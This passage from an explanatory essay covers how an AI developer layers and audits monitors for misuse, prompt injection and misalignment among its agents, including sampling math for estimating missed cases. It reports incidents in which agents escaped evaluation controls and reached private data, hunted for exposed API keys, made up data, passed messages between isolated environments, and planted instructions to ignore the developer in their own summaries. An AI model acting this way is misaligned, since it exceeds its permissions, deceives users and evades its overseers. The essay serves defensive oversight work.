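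But each layer can lose harmful sessions, and the later layers can't recover them. If each of the three layers in the example passes on 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, only 73% reach a person. Even if the investigator passed on every harmful session it received, only 81% would. The earliest layers therefore need low thresholds, especially for a threat as rare as misalignment.

This system doesn't target misuse by customers, and OpenAI handles safeguards for outside use of its Astra models separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work by stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors the model's behaviour. When it releases the model, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at a larger scale.

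Both threats exist inside and outside the company, but the evidence and the possible responses differ. Inside, most users are employees with known jobs, and the company can stop an agent without interrupting a customer's work. Outside, a stranger's request is much more likely to be malicious than an employee's. Injection can happen in both settings. An agent hijacked by a web page is also acting without authorisation, so the internal monitor might catch what it does without identifying the page as the cause.

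OpenAI evaluates its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. These methods have different gaps. Recorded incidents are real, but people have already noticed them, so a monitor may do better on them than on incidents that remain hidden. Simulated attacks can include behaviour nobody has seen, but they are limited by what their designers can imagine. An audit of current traffic can find unexpected behaviour if it includes sessions the monitor didn't flag.

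### Checking what the screens let through

The company can run such an audit by reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions. If it reviews a share s of them and finds m harmful ones, it can estimate that the screen missed m/s in total.

Suppose a screen flags 10,000 of a million sessions, and 90 of those are harmful. The company then reviews a random 5% of the other 990,000 sessions and finds three harmful ones. The estimated number of misses is 3/0.05 = 60, so the screen's estimated recall is 90/150, or 60%. Because the estimate is based on only three cases, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175, and recall from 34% to 88%.

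The audit also takes a lot of work, because the sample contains 49,500 sessions, almost five times as many as the screen flagged. The company could learn more from the same effort by sampling some sessions more heavily and weighting the results to compensate. For example, if it reviews half of the sessions in unusual local set-ups and 1% of the rest, each miss it finds in a local set-up represents two misses, and each miss elsewhere represents 100. The estimate remains sound as long as the company knows how likely each session was to be selected.

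Random sampling has an advantage over invented attacks because it uses real traffic and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. A person misusing the system, or a model, may learn to avoid the screen but still can't be sure of avoiding the sample. The misses that the audit finds are the examples needed to improve the next version of the screen.

How well it works depends on the threat. If the screen misses a tenth of each threat in the million-session example, a 5% sample would contain about five of the 100 missed cases of misuse, enough for a rough estimate. It would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one of the ten missed injections. Misalignment occurs in only one of the million sessions, so the sample would almost always contain no cases and couldn't show how well the screen detects it. Even if the screen missed every case, the company would need to sample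 5% of about 60 million sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling also measures only the screen, and the estimate depends on the reviewer recognising harmful sessions. If the reviewer misses half of those it receives, the true number that got past the screen is about twice the estimate. If the screen and the reviewer share a blind spot, the company could sample every session and still not find the harmful ones that fall in it.

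### The same signal, a different response

The Hugging Face break-in shows why a shared sensor still needs separate responses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls on their evaluation, gained internet access, exploited security flaws and reached some private data. OpenAI called it the most severe activity of this kind by its models so far (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

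A developer can use the same sensors to detect misalignment in its own AI system and a malicious customer exploiting a security flaw. It might respond to the customer by suspending the account. In the July incident, there was no customer to suspend, and stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others running, so the developer had to close the route to the internet and stop the evaluation.

Many security experts have argued that basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from both weaknesses the company could fix internally and models that had improved faster than it expected. If the experts are right, some of the most useful protection against misaligned agents doesn't involve detecting misalignment. For example, a network that blocks unapproved connections works equally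 well against hijacked and reckless agents.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, several of which would trigger sensors built for another threat. In one, a model searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another, and tried to use disposable email accounts. A monitor for stolen credentials could catch both, whether the idea came from the model or from a user. But when the model couldn't get the earnings data it had been asked for, it made the data up. To catch that, a monitor would have to compare the final answer with what the model had retrieved.

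In another incident, models working on separate training samples in supposedly isolated environments exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository. Coding agents ordinarily upload files to repositories, so a monitor can detect the exchange only by connecting the agent that wrote a message with the agent that used it. This sensor therefore has to cover several sessions.

The case that comes closest to crossing all the categories involved an unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family. The model inserted jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. A prompt-injection scanner could plausibly have flagged this text because it resembles what an attacker would plant.

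A developer would usually respond to an injection by discarding the text and letting the agent continue. Here, the agent had written the text itself, so discarding it would remove the evidence and leave the agent running. To choose the right response, the developer needs both a scanner that recognises suspicious instructions and a log of who wrote each piece of text.
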